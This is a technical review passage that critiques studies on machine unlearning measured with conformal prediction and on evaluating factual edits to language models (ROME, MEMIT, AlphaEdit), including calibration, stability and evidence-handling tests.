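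A true label in the prediction set is therefore not evidence of memory by itself. If a network mislabels 11% of unseen images, conformal prediction can reach 95% coverage only by including the true label for at least 6 of every 11 mistakes. When Shi and colleagues removed half the training data, the retrained network mislabelled 11% of the forgotten images, and its sets contained the true label for 57.3% of those. That share is nearly twice the 30.6% in the table, although neither retrained network had seen the images it was tested on.

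The share can also make a weak method look good. SSD has by far the lowest share in the table, but it mislabelled only 25 of the 5,000 images, so it had forgotten very little.

The gap between a network's coverage and the retrained network's is better evidence. By these counts, coverage of the forgotten images is higher than the retrained network's by 5.5 percentage points for SSD, 4.4 for fine-tuning and 1.8 for random labels. Shi and colleagues also measured coverage directly, averaging over three runs. The order was the same, but the gaps for fine-tuning and random labels were larger.

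| Method | Forgotten images, 95% level | Test images, 95% level | Forgotten images, 80% level | Test images, 80% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.1% | 94.4% | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 95.1% | 86.1% | 80.6% |
| Random labels | 97.0% | 94.9% | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| SSD | 99.6% | 94.5% | 92.2% | 80.3% |

The 80% level separates the methods better, because at 95% a network's coverage can exceed the target by at most five points. SSD's coverage exceeds that of retraining by 5.5 points at the 95% level and by 14.2 points at the 80% level. Shi and colleagues recommend the 95% level because many sets are empty at 80%, which distorts the ratio they propose. Empty sets don't distort a comparison of coverage alone.

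When the forget set is random, test images could serve as a rough substitute for a retrained network that requires less computation, since a network trained on neither the forgotten images nor the test images should cover both about equally often. At the 80% level, however, even the retrained network covered forgotten images 2.8 percentage points less often than test images, so the similarly small shortfall for random labels could have little to do with unlearning.

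### The conformal ratio and the unlearning loss

Coverage alone can't distinguish a well-informed set from one that lists every label. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues removed one subclass from a data set with 20 classes. The retrained network mislabelled 97.6% of the forgotten images but covered all of them, because every set contained all 20 labels. They therefore propose the conformal ratio:

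conformal ratio = coverage / average number of labels in a set

Here the ratio is 1/20, or 0.05. A low ratio on forgotten images means the sets often miss the true label, contain many other labels, or both.

Combining coverage and set size into one ratio can hide a difference between methods. On the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, SalUn, which updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set, had the ratio closest to the retrained network's (0.872 against 0.864). But SalUn covered 98.7% of the forgotten images, compared with 94.1% for retraining, and its larger sets offset most of this difference in the ratio. The random-labels method had a ratio of 0.788, which suggests more forgetting than retraining, even though its coverage was higher. Reporting coverage and set size separately avoids both problems.

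Shi and colleagues also turn the threshold into a training objective. For each forgotten image, they add this term to an existing unlearning method's loss, multiplied by a weight λ:

max(threshold − score of the true label, −0.01)

Minimising the term lowers the probability of the true label until its score exceeds the threshold by 0.01, after which the term has no further effect. The method recomputes the threshold in every epoch, using calibration images kept out of the final evaluation. With fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the share of forgotten images mislabelled differed from the share after retraining by 4.8 points without the new loss and by 0.7 points with it. The new loss added only half a minute to a 6.3-minute run.

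### Forgetting more than a retrained model

Shi and colleagues respond to the objection that retrained networks also cover forgotten images. They say they are showing only that the error rate is an unreliable measure, not that retraining produces fake forgetting, and they offer two criteria for different purposes. For user privacy, the conformal ratio should be close to the retrained network's. For removing biased, outdated or incorrect information, retraining is no longer the standard, and the ratio should be as low as possible on the forgotten images and as high as possible on test images.

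The privacy criterion resolves the objection. Under the other criterion, coverage below the retrained level counts as success, but it can also help an observer identify the forgotten data. When Shi and colleagues added their loss to retraining with λ = 1, the network mislabelled 17.7% of the forgotten images instead of 8.6%, while its error rate on test images rose only from 8.2% to 9.5%. Suppose an observer tries to pick out the forgotten images from an equal mix of forgotten and unseen ones. About 65% of the images this network mislabels would be forgotten ones, compared with 51% for ordinary retraining. Certified unlearning limits this kind of inference because it restricts departures from the reference model in both directions.

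Marking matters a lot if the forgotten images show patients who asked a hospital to delete their records, but it may not matter if they are mislabelled stock photographs.

### Unlearning defined by coverage

*Conformal Unlearning*, which Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay (2025) first released in August 2025, drops the comparison with a retrained model entirely. The user chooses two rates, α and β, and the prediction sets must meet two requirements:

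- They contain the true label in at least 1 − α of cases from the population worth keeping.
- They miss the true label in at least β of cases from the population to be forgotten.

The definition is meant for groups of records with something in common, such as a discontinued product category or one user's data. Alkhatib and colleagues exclude random sets and single records because a model that generalises well would cover those anyway.

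They prove a limit on how much a model can forget in this sense. Suppose the calibration set contains both populations in their natural proportions, and the forget group makes up a share π of all cases. Conformal prediction misses at most a fraction α of all cases, and the misses in the forget group alone account for πβ. Therefore

πβ ≤ α

With α = 5%, β cannot exceed 50% for a group that makes up 10% of cases, but it has no such limit for a group that makes up 1%. Calibrating only on the data to be kept also removes the limit, because the 95% rate then applies only to that population.

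β can reach 100% in a regression. Suppose the clinic's model has a separate parameter for night patients, who make up 2% of all patients, and predicts every wait to within 10 minutes. If the clinic adds 30 minutes to that parameter, every night prediction is wrong by at least 20 minutes. Intervals calibrated on all patients still extend at most 10 minutes either side of the prediction, so they miss every night patient's actual wait.

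Alkhatib and colleagues interpret a high miss rate as uncertainty about the forgotten group. In this example, however, the model's intervals for night patients are as narrow as those for everyone else, but in the wrong place. The model is therefore confident in a wrong prediction, which could harm a patient who relies on it.

A refined version of the definition counts only prediction sets small enough to be informative. In the paper's example with 20 document types, a set of ten labels that includes a confidential one may be too vague to count as a leak, while a set of five would count. The user might therefore consider sets of up to five labels for forgotten documents and up to seven for the rest.

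### Controlling the risk in outputs

In a later position paper, Alkhatib and colleagues extend the definition to any output that someone can judge acceptable or unacceptable, such as a reply that a grader checks for private information. The model must give acceptable outputs in at least 1 − α of retained cases and unacceptable ones in at least β of forgotten cases.

The case against using retrained models as the standard includes an ImageNet experiment. Retraining cut accuracy on the forgotten images from 84% to 33%, but the prediction sets still contained the true label almost as often as before. This result is hard to interpret without the sizes of the sets, since a model can maintain its coverage by listing many more labels. The example from image generation is more convincing. A model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences still drew recognisable pictures of SpongeBob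 SquarePants. Retraining without the copyrighted images could not have prevented this, because the model had never seen them.

Requirements on a model's outputs are also easier to test than its closeness to a model that nobody has trained. If 12 of 200 fresh cases from the forget group still have their true label in the prediction set, the 95% upper bound on coverage for that group is just under 10%. Alkhatib and colleagues say that anyone with labelled examples from both populations could run such an audit. But for some deletion requests, the auditor could get examples from the forget group only by keeping the data that someone wanted deleted.

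They also warn against meeting the definition by giving one fixed output for every forgotten input, because an outsider could then identify those inputs. They discuss three objections to their position:

- Data protection law covers the use of personal data as well as what a model outputs, so output tests may not satisfy it. They recommend separate work on the model's parameters for this purpose.
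- Someone has to choose which harm to measure. They consider this an advantage, because it makes the purpose of unlearning explicit.
- The calibration data may not resemble the inputs that people later use, especially if an attacker is probing the model. They suggest versions of conformal prediction that adjust for such shifts.

The last objection is the hardest to answer because correcting for a shift generally requires some information about it, and an attacker can keep changing the inputs. The bounds on text leakage have the same weakness.

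### Making predictions uncertain on purpose

Some people want a model to make no confident prediction about a particular input, whether or not that input was in its training data. *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition* (Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who posts a photograph of a harmless birthmark on a health forum. A compression error distorts the image, and an insurer's copy of a public skin classifier labels it melanoma. Retraining the classifier without the photograph would probably not change the label, because the model would generalise from similar images. Hiding the output wouldn't help either, because the insurer has the model's weights and can remove any filter.

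Ashiq and colleagues therefore change the weights so that the model gives every label about the same probability on protected images. They call the protection test-time privacy. Starting from the original model, they minimise

θ × (divergence from equal probabilities on protected images) + (1 − θ) × (ordinary loss on the other images)

They set θ to 0.75 because accuracy on the two CIFAR data sets fell sharply at higher values. They measure success by "confidence distance", which is the model's highest probability minus the probability that equal guessing would give. With ten labels, the distance is 0.9 for a fully confident prediction and zero when all labels are equally probable. On photographs of house numbers, their method reduced the average distance to less than a third of its original value, and test accuracy fell by only 0.04%. *Inducing Uncertainty for Test-Time Privacy*, the NeurIPS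 2025 version of the work, reports accuracy losses below 0.2% across several benchmarks.

A threefold reduction may not be enough to stop the insurer. If the distance falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the top label still has a probability of 40%, and the insurer can simply use that label. The theoretical limit on the distance doesn't rule this out. With N other training images and K labels, the limit is

√(2 × (1 − θ)/θ × N × ln K)

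For N = 45,000, K = 10 and θ = 0.75, this is about 263, although the distance can never exceed 0.9. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 would require θ to be within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of 1, leaving almost no weight on accuracy. Ashiq and colleagues note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

They also offer a certified version, which takes a Newton step towards the minimum of the combined objective and adds Gaussian noise. They tested it on logistic regression with handwritten digits. The certificate guarantees that the result is hard to distinguish from a model that minimises this objective, rather than from a retrained model. They note that no method can satisfy both certificates for overlapping forget sets.

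Prediction sets can be misleading about a model edited in this way. If the model gives all ten labels a probability of 10%, it is uninformative whatever the threshold, and each label has a score of 0.9. A threshold of 0.883 leaves the set empty, so coverage is zero, while a threshold of 0.95 includes all ten labels and gives full coverage.

Equal probabilities also make it obvious that someone protected the image. Ashiq and colleagues accept this because they aim to prevent harmful predictions and don't try to hide which images the provider protected. An insurer might still draw conclusions from someone's request for protection.

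### Slightly altered copies of forgotten images

An attacker can use a slightly altered copy of a forgotten image instead of the exact image. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) compared unlearned and retrained networks on copies of forgotten images altered too slightly for a person to notice. Sometimes both networks gave the same answer on the original image, but the unlearned one recognised more of the altered copies, an effect they call residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of forgotten images showed this effect after a change of size about 0.03.

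As with the leakage tests, the baseline should be the difference between two retrained networks, here the rate at which one recognises altered images that the other misses. Only the part of the 7% above that rate counts as evidence of memory.

Hsu and colleagues also argue that disagreement on altered inputs is inevitable even under certified unlearning, but their theorem supports much less than this. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the two models disagree on an image or on a nearby altered copy, and the bound is never more than

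2δ / (1 − e^−ε)

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 1 in 20,000. They also say that perfect indistinguishability would eliminate disagreement. That holds only if training always produces the same model, because two random procedures can have identical distributions and still produce different networks.

A certificate doesn't remove the practical concern, because it compares the probabilities of outcomes across many possible models, while an attacker has one particular model and can search for inputs that reveal something about it. The conformal coverage guarantee doesn't apply to those inputs either, because the attacker's choices make them unlike the calibration set.

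Hsu and colleagues propose a remedy, RURK, which finds altered versions of the forgotten images that the network still labels correctly and fine-tunes the network to stop doing so, while preserving accuracy on the remaining data. In their experiments, RURK reduced residual knowledge effectively. If applied too strongly, though, it could make the network worse at recognising these images than a retrained network would be, which would reveal that they had been forgotten.

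### Deletion requests that damage confidence

Unlearning can also affect confidence in predictions about people who never requested a deletion. In *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (August 2025), Qian, Zhao and colleagues consider an attacker who poses as an ordinary data provider and requests the deletion of carefully chosen training examples. The attacker aims to change the model's confidence on target images without changing its predicted labels, so that an accuracy check would not reveal the attack.

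The attacker makes the model underconfident by looking for deletions that shrink the gap between the two most probable labels for each target. The attack computes which parameter change would shrink the gap, then chooses deletions whose unlearning update points in nearly the same direction. This avoids testing every combination of deletions, which would require far too many unlearning runs. A second term in the objective keeps the targets' probabilities similar to those of ordinary images with the same predicted label, which makes the attack harder to notice.

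Qian and colleagues tested a combined attack that made some predictions overconfident and others underconfident. They measured the damage by expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Source of the probabilities | Before deletion | After random deletions | After the attack |
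|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own output | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.338 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.287 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.242 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.206 |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which recalibrate a model's probabilities, reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The underconfidence attack also disrupted conformal prediction on images of skin lesions. Two existing defences designed for other kinds of attack did not stop it.

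Deletions that the attackers designed for one unlearning method also worked against others, including SISA, which trains separate models on shards of the data and retrains only the affected ones. SISA involves no approximation, so the deletions themselves must cause some of the harm, and a provider could not avoid that harm by retraining without the deleted data.

The attack requires considerable access. In the main experiments, the attacker knows everything about the model and can request the deletion of training images that closely resemble the targets. Qian and colleagues also show that an attacker without access to the model can plan the deletions on a substitute network, but that attacker must still control suitable training examples.

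Recomputing the conformal threshold after the deletions would restore 95% coverage on average, but it might not restore coverage for the deleted records. If those records make up 1% of cases, the prediction sets could omit the correct label for all of them and still meet the overall rate. A provider would be more likely to notice this by checking coverage separately on held-out cases that resemble the deleted records.

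## Testing confidence after factual edits to a language model

Recomputing one threshold can restore an image classifier's coverage after an edit. Factual edits to a language model need other tests because the answers are free text, and an edit should change some answers but not others. The standard scores count how many answers are as intended. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 instead measure how confident the edited model is in its new facts, how stable its answers are around a single edit, and how well it judges evidence about unedited facts.

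### How a locate-then-edit method writes a fact

ROME and its successor MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods. They find where in the network a change affects the answer most, usually at the last token of the subject's name ("Needle" in "Space Needle") in a middle layer. ROME changes one weight matrix there, while MEMIT changes matrices in several layers to store many facts at once.

The matrix W turns an input vector k, called the key, into an output vector. An optimiser searches for an output m that would make the model give the new answer. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, explain, many of these methods then choose the change Δ that minimises some version of

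(sum over new facts of ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖²) + λ × (sum over other facts of ‖Δk‖²)

The first sum makes the edited matrix produce the wanted outputs. The second penalises changes to the outputs for a sample of other keys, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

Δ = (M − WK) Kᵀ (KKᵀ + λC)⁻¹

where the columns of K and M are the new facts' keys and wanted outputs, and C is the sum of kkᵀ over the other keys. A change that stores one fact has rank one, meaning that it responds to a single direction in the input and moves the output along a single line.

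ROME fits its one fact exactly. For any other key z, its change shifts the output by

Δz = (m − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹z) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction measures how much z overlaps with the edited key. For example, suppose C is the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and z = (0.6, 0.8). The fraction is then 0.6, so the other fact's output moves by 60% of the full edit. The output stays the same only if the keys have no overlap. Later layers may cancel the shift, or the shift may lower the right answer's probability but leave it the most likely answer.

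### What the standard scores count

Testers ask the edited question, reworded versions of it and some unrelated questions, and report the share of answers that pass. The efficacy and paraphrase scores depend heavily on the rule for passing:

- **Comparing probabilities.** The new answer must be more probable than the old one. An answer with a probability of 2% passes if the old one has 1%.
- **Teacher forcing.** The tester supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens and checks whether the model predicts the next one. A model that would have begun with "Illinois" still gets credit for "Institute of Technology" once the tester has supplied "Massachusetts".
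- **Free generation.** The model writes the whole answer itself, and a string match or another language model judges it.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used single edits to correct a Llama-2 model's wrong answers. Six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5% under free generation, although teacher-forced scores are typically around 96%. Two methods that store facts in added memory lowered the average, because their models often gave the right answer and then continued with something false. The other four averaged 52%. After 1,000 edits in sequence, average success fell to about 10%.

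A teacher-forced score is hard to interpret even as a relative measure. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an unedited Llama-3 model already scored 45.7%. The study also had models choose between their original answer and the new one, and some versions included "uncertain" as a third option.

| Editor | Teacher forcing | Free generation, exact match | Chose the new answer |
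|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and AlphaEdit have similar results in the first two columns of the table but very different results in the third. This shows only that, with RLEdit, the new fact didn't carry over from one format to another. The study goes further and concludes that editors like RLEdit produce the new words without replacing the stored belief, but choosing from a list is also a behaviour, so it isn't direct evidence of what the model believes.

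Other changes of format have similar effects. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counts an edit as successful only if the output contains the new answer and omits the old one. MEMIT's edits passed 90.9% of the time with no preceding text, and 46.4% when the preceding text related to the old answer. *CRANE* (2026) describes a model that reasons about images before it answers. The model's written reasoning explicitly rejected an edited fact, even though the edit had counted as a success under teacher forcing.

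*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests edited models on negated prompts. After the researchers changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English in the models, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". With MEMIT on one standard data set, a Llama-3 model gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. The researchers say that all nine editing methods collapsed on all four data sets, but on one data set the same model gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts. A useful baseline would be how often the unedited model completes negated prompts with its original answer, since some of this failure may predate the edit.

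One version of the locality score checks whether the edited model gives a reference answer to an unrelated question. Liu, Xu and colleagues' 2026 paper tested an unedited Llama-3 model on 2,000 such questions and found that its own answer matched the reference only 33% of the time. The model's teacher-forced score was 40.6% on the questions where its answer matched and 37.6% on the rest, so the score barely depends on whether the model knows the fact.

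In the other version, the question is about a related subject, and the model passes if the old answer is still more probable than the edit's new one. Suppose the old answer's probability falls from 90% to 30% while the new one's rises from 1% to 25%. The model still passes, although it has become much less reliable on that question. The 2026 paper recommends comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit. If all other answers are treated as one outcome, the Kullback–Leibler divergence in this example is 0.8, whereas it would be zero if the probabilities had not changed.

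All of these scores mark each question as a pass or a fail, so a model that gives the new answer with 40% confidence gets the same mark as one that gives it with 99% confidence.

### Calibration on the edited facts

*Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy after an edit. The experiments used five base models with three to eight billion parameters and an instruction-tuned version of each. The editing methods were ROME, MEND (which trains a small network to compute weight changes) and IKE (which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights alone).

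A model's confidence is the probability it gives its answer, multiplied across the answer's tokens. The researchers grouped answers into ten confidence bins and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) and a signed version of it, the miscalibration score (MCS):

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

MCS = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × (average confidence − accuracy)

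A third measure, ACE, is like ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of answers. MCS is the model's average confidence minus its overall accuracy, because the bins in its formula cancel out. A negative MCS means underconfidence, but MCS can be zero when a model is overconfident on some answers and equally underconfident on others.

Subtracting accuracy from confidence also makes it possible to recover the average confidence from the published tables. For reworded questions from a set of counterfactual edits, ROME had these effects:

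| Model | Accuracy before | Confidence before | Accuracy after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 18.4% | 15.2% | 52.9% | 42.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 21.6% | 32.0% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.0% | 12.7% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.5% | 24.3% | 64.2% | 55.6% |

Confidence rose in every row of the results table, but accuracy rose more. MCS fell for all ten models with ROME and for nine of them with IKE. MEND gave erratic results and sometimes failed to store the fact.

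The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. The measurements before and after the edit concern different answers, because the correct answer changed from the old fact to the new one. The two Qwen models also had zero accuracy before editing, which suggests a format mismatch rather than a complete lack of knowledge. With zero accuracy, they could not have been underconfident before the edit, and they show the largest shifts. MCS fell by an average of 10 points across all ten models, and by 7 points across the other eight.

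Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing methods stop as soon as the new answer is clearly more probable than the alternatives. ROME's stopping rule fits this explanation. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* that ROME's optimiser normally stops when the loss falls below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95%. On the exact prompts used for editing, the Llama-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen models answered correctly about 98% of the time, with an average confidence of 92% to 94%. Rewording the question lowered confidence further.

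Training on human feedback had the opposite effect. Before editing, the instruction-tuned models' confidence on reworded questions was on average 6 points above their accuracy, while the base models' confidence was 2.5 points too low. After editing with ROME, the tuned models were underconfident by 5 points and the base models by 11, so the two effects partly cancelled. The tuned models also had other instruction training, so the difference can't be attributed to human feedback alone.

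Underconfidence causes problems when a system acts on the model's probabilities. For example, a helpline that refers uncertain answers to a person would refer many correct answers about edited facts. Small differences in ECE are weak evidence here, because with 837 test prompts in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could score around 0.04 by chance. The published error bars account only for variation from the choice of prompts.

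### Stability around a single edit

An edited model can start an answer correctly and then contradict itself, and a score based only on the first token would still count the answer as a success. In one of Gu, Zhang and colleagues' examples, an edit made a model answer "Yes" when asked whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams, but the model then added that he had spent his whole career with the Golden State Warriors.

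They attribute such failures to interference between activations. A low-rank change UVᵀ shifts the output for another key z by U(Vᵀz), which is zero only if z is orthogonal to every column of V. The keys for real facts overlap, as in the 60% example, so some interference is likely.

Their stronger claim, that least-squares editing cannot avoid interference, doesn't follow. They argue that an edit and a protected fact are compatible only if their keys point in the same direction, but keys at right angles are also compatible. For example, with k = (1, 0) and z = (0, 1), a change along k leaves the output for z unchanged. They also define the protected directions as those at right angles to V, so the shift in those directions is zero by definition.

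A similar problem affects a table of matrix ranks for AlphaEdit, which tries to confine its changes to directions that other facts don't use. The ranks are 10 to 43 below the full rank of 14,336. The paper interprets this in two incompatible ways, in the main text as a sign that AlphaEdit protects very few directions, and in the appendix as a sign that very few directions remain free for editing.

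Removing the term in ROME's objective meant to preserve the model's other behaviour changed efficacy from 96.22% to 96.20% and locality from 98.39% to 98.28%. Either the term does little in a single edit or the scores don't measure its effect. When the researchers added an explicit penalty for overlap with five protected subjects, ROME did not converge within 1,000 steps if the penalty's weight exceeded 0.05.

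Their test for instability has four steps:

1. Write six paraphrases of a question and sample five answers to each.
2. Turn every answer into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, so that answers with similar meanings are close together.
3. Compute the average distance of answers from the centre of their own paraphrase's five answers. They call this aleatoric uncertainty, the usual term for randomness that more knowledge would not remove.
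4. Compute the average distance between the centres of different paraphrases. They call this epistemic uncertainty, the usual term for uncertainty due to missing knowledge.

The total, U, is the average of the two distances. After the edit, U was between 12% and 87% higher than before in all 36 combinations of model, method and data set.

| Method on Llama-3-8B | ZsRE | Recent facts | Counterfactual facts |
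|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 44% | 58% | 47% |
| MEMIT | 42% | 55% | 50% |
| AlphaEdit | 31% | 49% | 24% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57% | 84% | 26% |
| IKE | 40% | 79% | 16% |

Damage to the weights cannot explain why uncertainty grew with IKE, which only adds the new fact to the prompt, although Gu and colleagues list it among the methods that update parameters. Uncertainty grew about as much with IKE as with ROME on ZsRE, and more with IKE on recent facts. A conflict between the new fact and the model's existing knowledge could explain this growth, and might account for part of the growth with ROME too.

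The split into two kinds of uncertainty isn't justified. The centre of five sampled answers is itself random, so the centres of two paraphrases will differ even if rewording has no effect. If individual answers vary around their true centre with a typical distance s, then without any effect of rewording

average distance within a paraphrase ≈ s × √(4/5) = 0.89s

average distance between centres ≈ s × √(2/5) = 0.63s

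The supposedly epistemic part is therefore already 71% as large as the other part when there is nothing for it to measure. An edit that only made sampled answers 40% more varied would raise both parts by 40%, which is about the growth in the table. The fix is to work with squared distances and subtract the sampling noise:

variance due to rewording = ½ × (average squared distance between centres) − s²/5

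The first distance doesn't isolate irreducible randomness either. A model that doesn't know a birth year may guess a different one each time, and this variation adds to the part labelled aleatoric even though it comes from a lack of knowledge. The tables report only the total, so the main results don't depend on the split.

The paraphrases also limit what the total measures. The most abstract ones refer to, for example, the "sonic architect" behind an album, and a model may reasonably answer those differently. For the two sets of Wikidata facts, the researchers built the questions from the model's output about the subject. In one published example, the edit concerned Basil Hamilton's siblings, but the test question was about which actor played him in a television series.

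Human ratings offer only weak support. Raters scored answers to 20 edited questions and their neighbours from 0 to 5. The average score fell by 0.43 for AlphaEdit, 0.68 for MEMIT and 0.60 for ROME, while uncertainty grew by 35%, 43% and 54% respectively. The two measures rank the methods in the same order only if the falls in score are expressed as percentages, and two rankings of three methods match by chance one time in six. Scores before editing were also about a point lower for ROME than for the other two methods, which is odd if all three started from the same model and questions.

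### Judging evidence on facts nobody edited

Many deployed models answer using retrieved documents, which may contradict the information stored in their weights. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, tested whether 1,000 edits affect how a model resolves such conflicts about facts that were not edited. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test used the 174 of 500 candidate facts that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently under three different prompt templates. None of the 174 shared a subject with the edits.

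For each fact, Anand wrote one passage that agreed with the model's memory and three that supported a different answer. One of the three presented it as a genuine update, one as a plain false claim, and one as a false claim with unsupported authority. The measurement was

log P(other answer) − log P(remembered answer)

with the question, passage and both answers held fixed before and after editing. The sign of this margin shows which answer the model favours, and its size shows how strongly.

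A risk-coverage curve shows whether stronger preferences are more often right. The tester ranks the decisions from most to least confident, and for each cut-off plots the error rate among the decisions above it. The area under the curve is the average of these error rates. Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong. If the mistake is the least confident decision, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the area is 0.06. If it is the most confident, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the area is 0.52. Accuracy is 75% in both cases, but declining to answer when unsure would lower the error rate only in the first. Halving every margin leaves the area unchanged, because the ranking stays the same.

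Any large enough disturbance might worsen this ordering, so Anand compared the edits with random noise in the same layers, matched to the size of the edit in each layer. Tests with stronger noise showed how much harm general damage does.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Matched noise | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
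| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Strongest noise | 37.25% | 26.0 | 0.088 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, and the gentle version used cautious settings. Anand considers gentle LoRA the clearest case because its MMLU score didn't change. The scores move in steps of 0.25 points, which implies a test of 400 questions, of which both models got 251 right. With a test that size, the true difference could still be a few points. Gentle LoRA also nearly tripled perplexity, and noise that raised perplexity almost as much caused 82% as much harm. MEMIT is better evidence because it caused nearly the same rise in area with only a small increase in perplexity and a two-point drop on MMLU.

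An ordinary calibration test would have missed the problem. Expected calibration error was 0.296 for the unedited model and 0.299 after gentle LoRA.

Another control trained each edit towards a different fact's answer. After 100 edits, it narrowed the spread of margins as much as an aggressive LoRA setting did, so Anand attributed the narrowing to fine-tuning in general and removed that result from the main findings. After 1,000 edits, the control had ruined the model, so it was no longer informative.

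Anand compared MEMIT with noise that lowered MMLU scores slightly more than MEMIT did, and computed confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resampled whole facts. For plain false claims, MEMIT reduced the ratio of the margins' spread after editing to their spread before by 0.366 more than the noise did (95% interval 0.276 to 0.452). The intervals for the other two types of conflicting passage also excluded zero, but the interval for agreeing passages did not. These intervals are for the spread of the margins, not the area, and they account only for uncertainty from the choice of facts.

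MEMIT is deterministic, so Anand varied the order of the same 1,000 edits to see how much order affected the results. On Qwen, two orders gave rises of 0.102 and 0.107. On a Mistral model, gentle LoRA gave rises of 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047 across three orders, more than a threefold range. The 95% interval for their average runs from −0.03 to 0.22. All three rises were more than ten times the largest rise from matched noise, so harm on Mistral is likely, but three runs are too few to establish how much.

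The order of edits can determine whether a model remains usable. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, applied in three different orders, the Qwen model scored 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.75% on MMLU. Guessing would give 25%. Anand reports that efficacy stayed at 100% and locality looked normal in runs that left the model unusable.

The edits also made complete answers less accurate. Anand gave the models three retrieved documents for each question, one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT and to 47.1% after gentle LoRA. Real searches would rarely return such a difficult mix.

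The margins could not reliably identify which facts would go wrong. When one fact that failed was paired with one that didn't, the margin ranked them correctly 70% of the time for gentle LoRA. For MEMIT it did so 51% of the time, which is no better than chance and worse than the 60% from the model's confidence before editing. A provider could use the test to reject an edited model, but not to decide which of a MEMIT-edited model's answers to distrust.

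### Editing towards a set of probabilities

The editing methods in these studies all push the model towards a single answer. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) proposes SoftEdit, which targets several answers, each with its own probability. If seven of ten people call an object in a photograph a sofa and three call it a couch, the edited model should say "sofa" 70% of the time.

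SoftEdit learns a small change to the model's final layer for each edit and stores it separately. When a new question is close enough to a stored one, and a small language model confirms that it is a paraphrase, the system temporarily applies the change. The training loss has three parts:

- The first matches the probabilities of the answers' opening tokens to the target and trains the model to complete each answer.
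- The second makes the probabilities of plausible answers change together as the question changes, so that paraphrases keep a similar split.
- The third uses prompts that state one answer outright, and trains the model to choose it. This discourages the edit from imposing a 70–30 split on similar questions with a clear answer.

The researchers score how closely the model's split matches the target from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. On three language models, SoftEdit scored 0.93 to 0.95 for the edited questions and 0.70 to 0.73 for paraphrases. The best of the adapted older methods scored 0.55 on paraphrases. SoftEdit's paraphrase scores still leave plenty of room for improvement, since a model that gave a 95–5 split when the target was 70–30 would score 0.71. SoftEdit also changed predictions on roughly a quarter to a third of unrelated questions.

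The targets themselves have sampling error. In the image data, each target comes from ten people, and seven votes out of ten are compatible with a true share from 35% to 93%. A model that matched the 70% exactly would reproduce this panel's votes, but not necessarily the wider population's. Qiu and colleagues also use "calibration" to mean agreement with how people answer. That definition is appropriate for naming a sofa, but a model would also score well if it repeated a common misconception as often as people do.

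### An order for the tests

A provider can run the least demanding tests first and stop when a model fails. All of these studies used models with at most eight billion parameters, so their results indicate what can go wrong but not how often it will happen in a much larger model.

1. **Record the unedited model's behaviour.** Save its answers and probabilities for every test question, and measure locality as the change from these rather than agreement with a reference answer.
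2. **Check general ability after each batch of edits.** Use an exam such as MMLU together with perplexity, since either can look normal when the other doesn't. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* also recommends two language tasks, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, and suggests trying a few batch sizes.
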